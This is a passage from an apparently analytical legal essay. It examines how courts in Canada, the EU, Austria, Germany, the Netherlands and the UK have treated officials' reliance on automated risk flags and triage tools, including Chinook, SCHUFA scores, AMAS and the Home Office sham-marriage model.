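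When Kazim and Tomlinson wrote in 2023, courts had not yet applied these grounds to automation bias, and JCWI's claim against the streaming tool had ended without a ruling. Canadian judges have said more, but mostly about a tool that is not a triage system.

### Chinook and the tools people confuse with it

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) developed Chinook in 2018 to handle growing numbers of temporary residence applications. IRCC's *CIMM* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, describes it as a Microsoft Excel tool that displays information from the department's main case system more conveniently. The Federal Court (2024) explained in *Mehrara v Canada* that one part of Chinook arranges details such as age and marital status in columns, and that officers can review the application materials at the same time. In another part, an officer who wants to refuse an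 application can choose and adapt ready-made reasons.

IRCC denies that Chinook uses AI or recommends decisions. It measured an efficiency gain of 18–30% at overseas offices in December 2020, partly because officers spent less time reviewing each application. IRCC maintains that officers review applications as thoroughly as before, but gives no test results to support this. *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools leads lawyers* (Mach, 2026) reports that officers using Chinook were deciding applications without complete reviews.

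The ready-made reasons may also make an officer who is inclined to refuse less likely to reconsider, because they remove much of the work of writing a refusal.

Chinook can also display risk indicators, which alert officers to a trend or a particular concern. Officers submit these for entry into the tool, and IRCC says it does not use them to sort applications. Helpful keywords, such as those for weddings and conferences, can mark an application for faster processing. A risk indicator is a risk flag in the ordinary sense, but many applications go through Chinook without one.

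IRCC's triage models are closer to the British routing system. Mach describes a machine-learning tool that the department uses to process visitor visas and study permits. Prehar, in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, discusses a chart that a lawyer obtained through an access-to-information request. The chart divides applications into low, medium and high complexity, though Prehar could only presume that these categories reflect risk. The model appears to approve the eligibility of low-complexity applicants automatically and send the others to an officer.

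The Integrity Trends Analysis Tool (ITAT) looks for applications that match patterns associated with high risk. According to evidence described in *Mehrara*, its algorithms derive these patterns from past applications linked to bad outcomes, such as a finding of misrepresentation. A risk assessment officer receives a summary and decides whether to investigate, then passes any findings to the officer handling the application. Patterns that ITAT identifies can also become risk indicators in Chinook.

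People often confuse these tools. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, writes that IRCC uses Chinook to triage applications, which contradicts the department's own description. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* says Microsoft designed Chinook, although IRCC says it built the tool itself. These mistakes can hurt applicants in court, because a ruling that a display tool did not influence an officer is weak evidence about a model that decides which applications an officer sees.

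### The first Chinook cases

Canadian judicial review starts with the officer's reasons. Under *Vavilov*, a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, the judge usually asks whether the officer's decision was reasonable, meaning that the reasoning is coherent and justifies the result given the facts and the law. The judge does not normally reweigh the evidence. Courts presume that an officer considered everything in the file unless the applicant shows otherwise.

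Most immigration lawyers first heard of Chinook in 2021, when IRCC filed an affidavit about it in *Ocran v Canada*. Abigail Ocran was challenging the refusal of her study permit, arguing that the officer's reasons seemed contradictory, even inhuman. The court dismissed her claim in February 2022 without deciding whether IRCC should have included Chinook's spreadsheets in the court record. IRCC thought the result supported its position but acknowledged that Ocran had not directly challenged the tool.

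Majid Haghshenas applied for a work permit to start a company installing and servicing lifts and escalators in Canada. An officer refused, partly because his business plan forecast first-year profits of over $540,000 without evidence of any potential clients. Haghshenas argued that the decision came from AI and could not be reasonable until someone explained how machine learning had replaced human input. The Federal Court dismissed his claim in *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023). Justice Brown found that an officer had made the decision, and that the use of AI was irrelevant because the court's job was to assess whether the decision was reasonable and the procedure fair. He wrote that holding otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

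Karas calls this decision the leading authority, but it rests on little evidence about the software. Justice Brown accepted that AI had assembled information for the officer, though IRCC does not describe Chinook that way. According to Prehar, nobody had briefed the court on how the tool worked, and the government's written arguments had not rebutted Haghshenas's description of it. The court made a broad statement about AI in a case about a tool that probably wasn't AI, with no evidence of how the tool had affected the officer.

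In *Raja v Canada*, later in 2023, the applicant argued that Chinook processed applications too quickly for an officer to assess them properly. Justice Ahmed rejected the argument because Raja had no evidence that the tool had caused the officer to miss anything important. Prehar found the ruling encouraging because an applicant with such evidence might still succeed.

Two other applicants that year did better by challenging the officers' reasons. The officer in *Safarian v Canada* had refused a study permit largely in standard phrases that appeared to come from Chinook. Justice Grammond set the refusal aside because the phrases made no sense on the facts, though he did not object to standard phrases as such. In *Khosravi v Canada*, he concluded that the officer had not considered the applicant's explanation of her study plan. He didn't know whether Chinook had caused this, but warned that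 a decision may well be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a "truncated vision of the application".

These are the kind of visible errors that Kazim and Tomlinson describe. Safarian did not have to prove why the officer chose an illogical sentence, and Khosravi did not have to prove that Chinook had hidden her study plan.

The reported judgments may be unrepresentative. Prehar says the parties settled many Chinook challenges before a hearing, and if the government tends to settle claims it expects to lose, judges will mostly see the weaker ones. Prehar believes the government chose to fight *Haghshenas* as a test case.

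### A 1,105-page affidavit

Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, had a place on a management course at Royal Roads University in Canada. She had run a production workshop until the pandemic halted it, and wanted the management skills to build a successful one. She planned to bring her son, while her husband stayed in Iran. An officer refused her study permit, doubting that the course was a logical step in her career and that her family ties were strong enough to make her return. According to the case notes, the officer had processed the file "with the assistance of Chinook 3+".

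Mehrara's lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, supplied evidence that *Haghshenas* had lacked. William Tao, another immigration lawyer who was researching automation in government, swore an affidavit of 1,105 pages (1,046 of them exhibits). The government asked the court to exclude all of it. Justice Battista admitted it because it helped him understand the technology, but gave no weight to the many parts he considered legal argument. Mehrara's side also cross-examined the officer. Cross-examination is rare in English judicial review and would be a real advantage to someone like Dina.

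They argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion. They pointed out that she had not produced the user manuals and that her affidavit resembled another officer's, and they estimated that she had little time to review the application. The Federal Court found all this speculative. The missing manuals did not show that she was unable to decide independently, and government lawyers might have suggested the wording of both affidavits. The time estimate depended on untested assumptions that the government disputed. Croydon's daily benchmarks would have been better evidence of review time, because they came from the office itself.

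Mehrara also asked the court to stop presuming, in every Chinook case, that the officer had considered all the evidence. Justice Battista refused, but added that the presumption should not be hard to overcome when an officer fails to discuss evidence that clearly matters. The applicant can overcome the presumption with her own documents and the officer's reasons, without seeing everything on the officer's screen.

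The argument about risk indicators failed on the facts. Mehrara's application had none, as shown by the "N/A" in the relevant field of the case system. The officer testified that she did not know what Chinook's risk indicators were, and Justice Battista concluded that the indicators played no part in her decision. He thought concerns about ITAT were legitimate, because problematic categories could reach Chinook and bias officers. But the applicants' own evidence described a firewall and an anti-bias process between ITAT's findings and the indicators that officers saw.

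The officer's testimony is good evidence that no risk indicator in Chinook influenced her. It doesn't show whether a triage model had sorted the application before she received it, and the judge did not discuss that possibility. It also raises a concern about other cases, because an officer who saw a flag without knowing what it meant might ignore it or give it far too much weight.

The lawyers also wanted the officer's working notes, which are temporary reminders in Chinook that a user manual compares to sticky notes. Justice Battista refused to require their disclosure. He held that the final reasons had replaced the notes and that an officer's earlier thoughts are at most marginally relevant to whether those reasons are adequate. He also thought judicial review would become unworkable if courts had to examine such notes when an officer had already given reasons. He did not require disclosure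 of the spreadsheets either, because everything in them except the working notes was also in the main case system.

This makes sense when an applicant claims that the reasons are bad, but less sense when she claims that the officer depended on a flag. If an officer wrote "high risk, refuse" before opening the study plan, that note could be the best evidence in the case. Justice Battista answered that relevance depends on what the applicant has pleaded. Mehrara first complained of unreasonable and missing reasons, and developed the detailed arguments about Chinook later. Another applicant could plead fettering from the start, but the court may call the claim speculative if she has no evidence of it yet. If she leaves it out, the records that might prove it may be irrelevant.

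There might be no records to request, because IRCC deleted Chinook's material daily. IRCC says the tool does not store data so as to avoid creating another database of personal information. Mehrara's lawyers had not applied for an order to produce the material because they thought it would be pointless, but Justice Battista still considered the issue. He ruled that the court record was complete in her case but warned that it might not be in others, especially where there were risk indicators. He therefore wrote that the daily deletion "may not reflect best practice".

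Mehrara still won because the officer had not explained why leaving her husband in Iran while bringing her son to Canada would weaken her reasons to return, or why the officer doubted her detailed career plan. Justice Battista set the refusal aside and ordered a different officer to decide again. Mehrara could therefore have succeeded without the 1,105 pages. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that judicial review is a poor way to learn about internal software unless the reasons given for a decision reveal a problem, and suggests that campaigns put more effort into access-to-information requests and new legislation.

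### "Clear evidence"

Later applicants who challenged the use of the software with less evidence also failed. In *Espinoza Cotacachi v Canada* (2024), according to Mondaq's summary, the applicant argued that the officer's reliance on Chinook was evident from the similar reasons he gave her and her relatives and from how quickly he decided. The court replied that the family had relied on the same documents, so different reasons would have been more worrying. It also held that her description of how Chinook worked was speculation, without the "clear evidence" that the court required. Her argument might have been stronger if strangers with different circumstances had received the same paragraphs.

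In *Pjetracaj v Canada* (2025), the court repeated that using Chinook does not make a decision unreasonable or unfair without "clear evidence". Mondaq suggests that a new and demanding standard of proof may be developing, but that may read too much into the phrase. In *F.H. v McDougall* (2008), the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed that civil cases have a single standard, under which a claim must be more likely true than not, and that evidence must always be clear enough to meet it. *Pjetracaj* was also a poor case for setting a new standard, because there was no evidence that the officer had used Chinook.

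Yazdani (2026) reports in *The Federal Court's dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals* that the Federal Court rejected a claim of "mass refusal" in *Kamyab v Canada*, a 2026 case about the same category of work permit as *Haghshenas*. A large number of refusals is weak evidence that officers depended on the software unless there is a suitable comparison, such as similar applications that officers decided without it.

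A refugee case later in the year involved a more obvious error. In *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, Mach (2026) reports a judge's finding that the citation had undermined the decision. An applicant can prove this kind of error by checking whether the citation exists, without knowing whether a person or a machine made the mistake.

*Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes the Federal Court's approach as cautious and conventional. An applicant has to connect the tool to a specific error, such as a failure to consider important evidence. Karas adds that applicants often cannot get the information they need to do this.

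### Are reasonable reasons enough?

There is a good case for Justice Brown's view that the software is irrelevant if the officer's reasons are reasonable. An applicant can test the reasons with documents she already has, whereas a dispute about software can cost more than most visa applicants can pay. Many things influence officers, including tiredness and the previous file, and courts don't investigate these without some sign that they mattered. As Administrative Law Matters notes, the law generally protects officials' internal deliberations for similar reasons. Mehrara's victory also shows that an applicant can get a new decision without proving anything about the software.

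The objection is that an officer can let a flag determine the result and write plausible reasons afterwards. Karina Juma, who co-founded a monitoring group with Tao and Ziaie Moayyed in 2025, argues that a tool in effect makes a recommendation if the way it sorts or presents information leads an officer to a different result. Chinook also makes plausible reasons easier to write because it supplies some of the sentences.

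Mario Bellissimo, an immigration lawyer, gave Daily Hive an example of refusal reasons with the same timestamp as the processing of the application. IRCC responded that its tools don't refuse applications or recommend refusal. The matching timestamp is suspicious but hard to interpret, because an officer might have clicked a button without reading anything, or might have read for 20 minutes before saving the decision and the reasons together.

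How well a review of reasons detects dependence on a flag depends on whether that dependence shows in the reasons. Take the 51 refusals in the earlier example, six of which the flag caused, and suppose that all 51 applicants sue and the court finds inadequate reasons in ten cases. If inadequate reasons are as common among the six as among the other 45, the court will overturn about nine refusals that would have happened anyway and only about one that the flag caused. It will catch more of the six if the flag makes officers stop reading early, because their reasons will then tend to omit important evidence. But the refusal letter may look sound if the flag makes an officer see Dina's irregular payments as suspicious, or if the officer fears being blamed for granting a flagged application.

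Justice Brown's view is also hard to reconcile with the law on fettering. In *Stemijon Investments v Canada* (2011), the Federal Court of Appeal held that a decision resulting from fettered discretion is unreasonable in itself, even if an officer with an open mind could have reached the same decision. The court must therefore also assess how the decision was made. It is not enough that an officer made the final decision, since the housing minister in *Lavender* also signed his own refusal.

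The comparison with tiredness is also imperfect. Tiredness leaves no record and affects a few files, whereas an office can record every flag and may show the same one to hundreds of officers. A flag's influence is therefore easier to study than most influences on a decision, and mistakes are more likely to recur. Canadian courts can examine risk tools when a case requires it, as the Supreme Court did in *Ewert v Canada* with tools used to assess prisoners.

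In *Mehrara*, Justice Battista held that risk indicators did not belong in the court record because they had played no part in the decision. That reasoning may allow a compromise in which IRCC must disclose an indicator that did play a part, even if the officer's private notes stay out of court. But if IRCC has to disclose a flag only when the officer admits relying on it, applicants will rarely see one. A better rule would require IRCC to disclose every flag the officer could see. The applicant would still have to prove that a flag affected the decision, but the court would at least know that the flag existed.

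## When does European law treat a flag as the decision itself?

Under EU data protection law, producing an automated score can itself count as a decision if officials depend heavily enough on the score. Producing it is then unlawful unless a legal exception applies. An applicant can therefore challenge the score without finding a fault in the official's reasons, whereas an English or Canadian judge in a visa case starts with the official's decision. Someone still has to establish how much the score mattered, and Austrian and German courts have accepted very different evidence on that point.

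### SCHUFA's score and the bank's refusal

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law allows it and provides suitable safeguards. A visa or benefits office would normally have to rely on such a law.

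The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 7 December 2023 that Article 22 can apply even when a human makes the final decision. It could therefore cover a flagged visa application that an official decides. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit reference agency that calculates the probability that a person will pay their debts and supplies it to banks. SCHUFA argued that it only provided a number and that the bank made the decision.

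The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The calculation was fully automated, so it also met the "solely" condition. The Court held that the score met the last condition, a significant effect on the customer, if the bank's action "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refused a consumer loan in almost every case where the score was too low.

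The bank employee's involvement therefore did not stop Article 22 from applying. The employee's behaviour mattered only as evidence of how strongly the bank relied on the score. The Court worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain its score and the bank generally couldn't explain it.

This means the legal position changes once an official depends heavily enough on a flag. Below that threshold, the official's decision is the only one, and the applicant has to challenge it. Once the threshold is crossed, Article 22 prohibits the scoring unless an exception applies, even if nobody affected has complained. That prohibition can have much wider consequences than a finding of fettered discretion, which usually overturns one refusal.

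The Court did not say how strong the influence must be, and the refusal rate alone is a poor measure of it. One office might refuse 95 of every 100 people with a bad score, but would refuse 92 of them anyway because their income is too low. Another might refuse 51, but would refuse only 30 without the score. The first office looks more like the bank in the SCHUFA case, yet the score changes seven times as many outcomes in the second. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the German court had also observed that banks refused loans that otherwise looked worthwhile. This is better evidence of dependence because it suggests what the banks would have done without the score.

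Whether Article 22 applies also depends on how an office produces its flags. If a clerk applied Dina's four tests by hand and wrote "complex" on the file, there would be no automated decision to challenge, even if every official followed the label.

### Three groups of job seekers

Austria's public employment service began developing a triage system called AMAS in 2016. It used ten kinds of data, including age group, sex, education, health impairments and care duties, to estimate a job seeker's chance of being in work for a certain number of days within a set period. AMAS then placed each person in one of three groups, which affected the support they received, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

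| Group | Estimated chance of work | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Service clients | High | Emphasis on finding a job quickly |
| Advice clients | Medium | Intensive support, with all services available |
| Care clients | Low | 90–95% of support measures, but no expensive specialist training |

A "low" result from AMAS could work like a risk flag because a job seeker could lose support because of it. Suppose a 54-year-old bookkeeper with back trouble has just taught herself to use new accounting software. AMAS recorded education on a three-point scale and left out motivation, so it would miss this. If it put her in the low group and her adviser left her there, she could not get an expensive specialist course, though she could still get most other help.

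The employment service planned to make advisers use AMAS from 1 January 2021. In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned its use from that date unless the service had a suitable legal basis by then. The service's guidelines left the final classification to advisers, but the authority feared that some would simply adopt the computer's result.

The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020, holding that Article 22 covered only decisions made without any human intervention. The authority had argued that shorter appointments would lead advisers to copy the score routinely. The court treated this as a question of whether the employment service controlled its staff properly, separate from whether AMAS was lawful.

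The authority appealed to Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, which waited for the SCHUFA ruling and gave its own judgment two weeks later (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023). The court accepted that the employment service had a legal basis for processing the data but set aside the lower court's judgment because of Article 22. The advisers' final say was not enough to rule out Article 22, since the bank in the SCHUFA case also had the final say. Training and instructions might show that advisers did not classify people *solely* on the basis of AMAS, but AMAS could still be decisive.

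The Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back for an oral hearing because the lower court had not established what else advisers considered or how much weight they gave it. It also warned that if AMAS did amount to an automated decision, the employment service would need a law permitting it, and the statute governing the service did not permit it.

This judgment matters for other public bodies because it applied the SCHUFA test within a single organisation, and most of the triage systems described so far are also used by the public body that runs them. SCHUFA produced the score and a separate bank used it, so a customer could struggle to get an explanation from either. The employment service ran AMAS and also employed the advisers, so it could explain both the score and the classification. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied the same test despite this possible reason to treat AMAS differently.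 In June 2026, in a dispute about access to information, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) restated that profiling is itself a decision when it largely guides what someone else then does.

### Did advisers judge for themselves?

The Federal Administrative Court decided the AMAS case again on 1 September 2025 and ruled for the employment service. The court now accepted that a human's final say was not enough by itself, but found that advisers played a substantive part. According to Eurofound (2025), an EU agency that studies working life, the court also found that advisers kept full authority to decide.

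PPC Land lists the evidence behind this finding. Advisers were trained to assess a person's prospects independently, including factors that AMAS missed, such as debts or housing problems. They interviewed each job seeker before making the assessment. They could see an explanation of the AMAS result and ask a designated colleague to check whether the result was plausible. They could correct the result, and sometimes had to, and the software could not overwrite their correction. Managers could monitor the corrections and step in if an adviser seemed to accept every result.

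The interview is probably the best of this evidence. An adviser who has just talked to the bookkeeper for half an hour may know about her new skills, whereas a visa official may never meet the applicant. Protecting corrections from the software also removes one practical reason not to make them.

But most of the evidence concerns what advisers were told to do and what the software allowed. It doesn't establish how often they disagreed with AMAS, or whether they would have classified people differently without seeing its result. The employment service had started a pilot in late 2018, but compulsory use never began. The court found "no indications" that advisers would treat AMAS as decisive despite their instructions, but this is not very reassuring because nobody had been able to observe the system in normal use.

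Hotline workers in Allegheny County had similar powers, but a risk score still changed their decisions. This suggests that a right to disagree is weak evidence of how often people will use it, though it does not prove that AMAS would have been decisive.

The court had no ordinary practice to examine because the authority had banned AMAS before compulsory use started, and waiting for some would have exposed job seekers to a system that might be unlawful. During the pilot, advisers could have interviewed each person and recorded their own classification before seeing the AMAS result. If they had then changed, say, 30 of every 100 classifications to match AMAS, the court would have had much stronger evidence of reliance than a training manual. A rate of two in 100 would have made the employment service's case much more convincing.

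Monitoring corrections is less useful, because advisers who leave most AMAS results unchanged may be copying them or may simply agree.

### Why would a bank pay for a score?

Some German courts have been willing to infer a score's influence without evidence from inside the bank. *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a judgment by the Bavarian regional court LG Bayreuth, concerns a woman who had asked one bank after another for consumer loans of around €2,500 or €3,000. They all turned her down, mostly without giving reasons.

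The Bayreuth court presumed that SCHUFA's score had been decisive, because the banks paid for it and SCHUFA had a central role in the credit market. SCHUFA could rebut this presumption, but it offered no evidence of how its customers made their decisions. It relied partly on contracts that prohibited customers from processing the score automatically. The organisation in the AMAS case also pointed to instructions, but the Bayreuth court was not persuaded by this kind of evidence.

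The woman still had to show that a lender had received a score and refused her a particular loan. The judge went through SCHUFA's list of enquiries with her, and she ruled out some of the entries herself. The court rejected most of her claims but awarded her €3,000 in compensation, about as much as she had been trying to borrow.

The inference from payment is rather weak. People pay for a survey before buying a house but may still buy it after a bad report, and a bank could likewise pay for a score as one consideration among several. LG Bayreuth gave a stronger reason when it said that a mass-market lender would be very unlikely to look again at an applicant with a bad score. That reason at least concerns what lenders do, though the court heard no evidence from any lender.

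PayTechLaw's overview of the German cases describes a split over how much evidence of a score's influence is required. The regional court in Bamberg inferred influence from commercial use of the score, together with letters from banks. The Leipzig court went further and thought an abstract risk of influence was enough. Higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich instead required specific evidence that the score had determined the decision. They pointed out that lending law requires banks to consider matters such as income and assets. Another Bavarian ruling, *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), held that a mere possibility of influence was insufficient.

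The higher courts were right that the EU Court had not told them to presume influence in every case. But a law requiring banks to consider income doesn't show that they give it much weight. The Home Office pointed to a similar duty in 2017, when it answered concerns about the streaming tool by saying that officials had to assess every application against the Immigration Rules.

Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, ruled on four SCHUFA cases on 21 October 2026. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, explains that if SCHUFA sends a bank a score and a refusal follows shortly afterwards, the court presumes that the score triggered the refusal, so the claimant doesn't have to obtain the bank's internal memos. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, also thinks the ruling makes such cases considerably easier to prove.

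SCHUFA lost only in part. Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, reports that the court partly set aside the earlier judgments and ordered new hearings. A person can demand a detailed explanation of a score only if it has had a concrete effect on them. The ruling therefore resolves part of the split in the claimant's favour, but it requires an actual refusal and rejects Leipzig's view that an abstract risk is enough.

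The same presumption may not work for government flags. A triage system flags an application before an official decides it, so the flag comes before every flagged refusal, whether or not it caused the refusal. The office in the earlier example refuses 51 of every 100 people with a bad score and would refuse 30 of those 51 without it. A presumption that the score caused each refusal would be wrong in 30 of the 51 cases.

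Still, a rebuttable presumption would give the public body a reason to produce its records, and the body can compare flagged and unflagged decisions much more easily than the applicant can. The presumption would be fairer if the applicant first had to show something more than timing, such as a large gap in refusal rates between similar cases.

The German rulings were about private credit, and a court might treat a public body differently. German administrative courts also investigate the facts themselves, so they may have less need for a presumption that helps one side prove its case.

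A new German provision on scoring, which took effect on 20 November 2026, may also change the legal consequences of SCHUFA's influence. PayTechLaw described the draft as an attempt to create a legal exception to Article 22, especially for credit scores. If the provision complies with EU law, proof that a score was decisive will no longer be enough to show that the scoring was unlawful.

### Selecting people for a check

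A credit score helps a bank decide whether to lend. Many government flags only determine whether an official takes a closer look, and it is less clear whether that counts as a decision under Article 22.

The question was urgent in the Netherlands because of a limit in Dutch law. A general exception lets public bodies make some fully automated decisions that are necessary for their work, but it does not cover decisions based on profiling, meaning automated processing that evaluates personal characteristics or behaviour. If a risk selection is a profiling decision with significant effects, the public body needs a more specific law to permit it.

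The Dutch finance ministry asked the state's lawyers, Pels Rijcken, about the software that selects tax returns and benefit claims for manual checks. Their *Advies over geautomatiseerde selectietechniek* (2024) gives examples of selection criteria, including high deductions relative to income, past fines, a post office box as an address, and many people registered at one home. The lawyers interpreted profiling broadly and, according to a later study of Dutch government practice, thought that automated risk selection probably could amount to an automated decision.

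The Dutch data protection authority was more permissive in October 2024. It advised that risk selection is not necessarily an automated decision, and that no specific law is needed if any consequences for the person begin only after meaningful human intervention. If a benefits office stops someone's payments as soon as software flags their claim, even a careful review by an official six weeks later would come too late to meet that condition, because the person would already have gone six weeks without money.

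The authority also expected public bodies to examine the risk of discrimination before using a tool, check for it periodically afterwards, and make the selection clear enough to the people affected. They should also make sure that being selected doesn't automatically have other significant effects.

This position is consistent with the SCHUFA ruling only if "meaningful" human intervention is a demanding requirement, because in that case too a human could have intervened before the bank refused. So an official who almost always follows the flag should not satisfy the Dutch authority merely by opening the file first.

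In *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) examined whether public bodies followed this advice. They sent a questionnaire to 86 organisations, received 36 complete replies and held group discussions with 11 organisations. From what these organisations described, the Article 22 prohibition did not seem to apply to their tools.

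That is modest evidence, because the network of public service providers that commissioned the study represents the organisations it examined, and the researchers did not investigate how officials used the tools. Some organisations were still working out which tools they had. Many said that a risk score did not change how an official assessed the case. They may be right, and comparing decisions made with the flag visible and with it hidden would test this.

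Drouen and colleagues also found that organisations had generally not considered the risk of discrimination explicitly when developing and managing the tools. They could not rule out that older tools selected some people for checks more often than others. Being checked more often can be a serious burden even if officials review each file independently. Someone whose claim is checked every year has to find the same receipts each time and has more chances to make a mistake.

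### Passenger data and the work of the reviewer

The EU Court was more specific about human review in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, June 2022), a case that did not depend on Article 22. It concerned EU rules under which airlines send passenger data to national authorities. Software compares the data with police databases and with criteria meant to identify people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The rules require a person to review every match individually before the authorities act on it.

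The Court held that reviewers need clear, objective criteria for deciding whether a match really points to someone who may be involved in such offences. They must also be able to check that the software has not discriminated. The authorities must keep records of the review and give its result priority over the software's. The Court ruled out self-learning systems that could change the assessment criteria without human intervention.

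This requires more than letting an official disagree. A visa office with comparable rules would have to explain what kind of evidence should lead an official to dismiss a "high risk" label. Dina's official might have to check whether her income was correct and whether seasonal work explained the irregular payments, and then record the answers. That record would give a judge far more to examine than a statement such as "I considered all the circumstances."

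In 2018 and 2019, human review found that at least five out of six people identified by the software were incorrect matches. This high error rate concerned the Court. The figure is more encouraging about dependence, because reviewers evidently rejected most of the software's matches, though they could still have depended on it too much in the remaining cases.

The ruling interprets rules on passenger data, so it does not automatically impose the same duties on a benefits or visa office. But it usefully describes what a serious human review might involve.

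### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but has since changed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

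Under this test, as under the SCHUFA ruling, a signature at the end is not necessarily enough. But this test concerns the human's part in the decision, whereas the SCHUFA test concerns the score's influence on it, so the two can give different results. Suppose an official reads Dina's bank statements carefully, but the "complex" label makes the irregular payments look suspicious and tips the decision towards refusal. A court would probably still find that a human was meaningfully involved.

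The case would be easier if an official had refused her after looking only at the label. The difficult cases fall between these two, such as when an official spends three minutes on a file and reads some of it. The duty to consider profiling gives Dina's lawyers a reason to ask about the label, but the Act does not specify how much the label may influence a decision. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling, but they do not have to follow it because it came after Brexit.

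Proving that no human was meaningfully involved would also achieve less in Britain than it might in the EU. The new British rules generally allow significant automated decisions, but restrict those that use especially sensitive data, such as health information, more tightly. The public body must provide safeguards, including information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result. Dina might therefore gain only a review by another official. If that official sees the same label and has the same daily target, she may not be much better off.

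### Oversight from December 2027

The EU's AI Act deals with dependence earlier, when someone designs a system or puts it into use. Under Article 14, providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include assessing whether people qualify for essential public benefits and helping officials examine visa applications.

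These duties could improve the conditions in which officials work, but they do not limit how much officials may depend on flags. The training and correction powers in the AMAS case would count as evidence of oversight, although how advisers would behave remained uncertain.

The duties for these uses were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act may never cover some triage systems, because its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A visa office that uses fixed if-then rules, as the Dutch foreign ministry does, may therefore have no oversight duty under Article 14.

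## What records can a flagged person obtain?

When the Home Office suspects that a couple are marrying only to get round immigration rules, it can delay their wedding and investigate. The couple receive a letter about the investigation, but the Public Law Project (PLP), a legal charity, says nobody tells them that software helped to select them.

To show that an official depended too heavily on a flag, a claimant would ideally have six kinds of record. The table gives the main UK legal route to each and the usual obstacle.

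| Record | Main route | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a flag existed | Request for one's own personal data; public registers of tools | Letters don't mention the software, and registers describe tools, not individual cases |
| The flag's value and the reasons for it | Request for one's own data; duty to give reasons | Exemptions for crime and immigration control |
| What the official saw | Request for case notes; disclosure in judicial review | The agency did not save the screen, or a court thinks it irrelevant |
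| Training and targets | Freedom of information request; inspection reports | Redactions, and documents that are out of date |
| Decision logs | Disclosure in judicial review | The claimant must sue first, and the logs may not exist |
| Outcome data by flag | Freedom of information request | The agency says it holds no such analysis, or that finding it would cost too much |

PLP spent more than three years trying to obtain some of these records for the software that sorts proposed marriages.

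### How a couple passes or fails

Registrars must refer a proposed marriage to the Home Office if either partner is not British or Irish, lacks settled status under the EU scheme, and has limited immigration status or cannot prove an exemption. The Upper Tribunal's *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024) describes how, in England and Wales, software then compares the couple's details with a set of risk factors and gives them a "pass" or a "fail". Couples who pass can marry after the usual 28 days' notice. Those who fail have to wait longer while officials investigate, and are unlikely to get permission to marry if they have no good excuse for refusing to cooperate.

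The Home Office describes a fail in its guidance as a sign of "reasonable suspicion" that the relationship is not genuine. This is a stronger claim than the "complex" label on a visa application, and it means an official who opens a failed case starts with something close to a conclusion.

Public Law Project (2021) found that the Home Office had used the tool since at least April 2019. According to the Legal Action Group, it is a random forest, a machine-learning model that combines the results of many decision trees. It originally used eight risk factors, and the Home Office has revealed three of them: unusual behaviour noted by the registrar, the number of journeys the couple have made together, and the difference in their ages.

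Nationality is not one of the eight criteria, but results differ by nationality. In *Public Law Project v The Information Commissioner* (2023), the law professor Joe Tomlinson gave the First-tier Tribunal evidence about a poorly labelled graph that the Home Office had released. The graph showed that couples with a Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian partner failed 20–25% of the time, compared with about 15% for couples with a Pakistani partner and 10% for those with an Indian partner.

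Reuben Binns, a computer scientist who also gave evidence, said biased training data could explain these gaps, but so could real differences in how often people enter sham marriages. He also suggested that a risk factor such as a large age gap might predict sham marriages in most of the population but be ordinary among genuine couples in a small minority. The model would then tend to fail genuine couples from that minority, even if it was accurate overall.

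Outcome data would help to choose between these explanations. In *Thousands of couples face ‘humiliating’ Home Office sham marriage checks*, openDemocracy published figures it had obtained under freedom of information law. Between 2016 and 2022, registrars referred 107,432 cases. Officials investigated about 15,000 of them and found 1,319 sham marriages, which is 1.2% of referrals but nearly 9% of investigations. The figures begin before the tool was introduced, and openDemocracy does not break down the sham marriages by nationality. If investigators confirmed 9% of suspicions about Indian couples but only 3% about Greek ones, that would suggest the tool was failing too many genuine Greek couples.

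### Three years of requests

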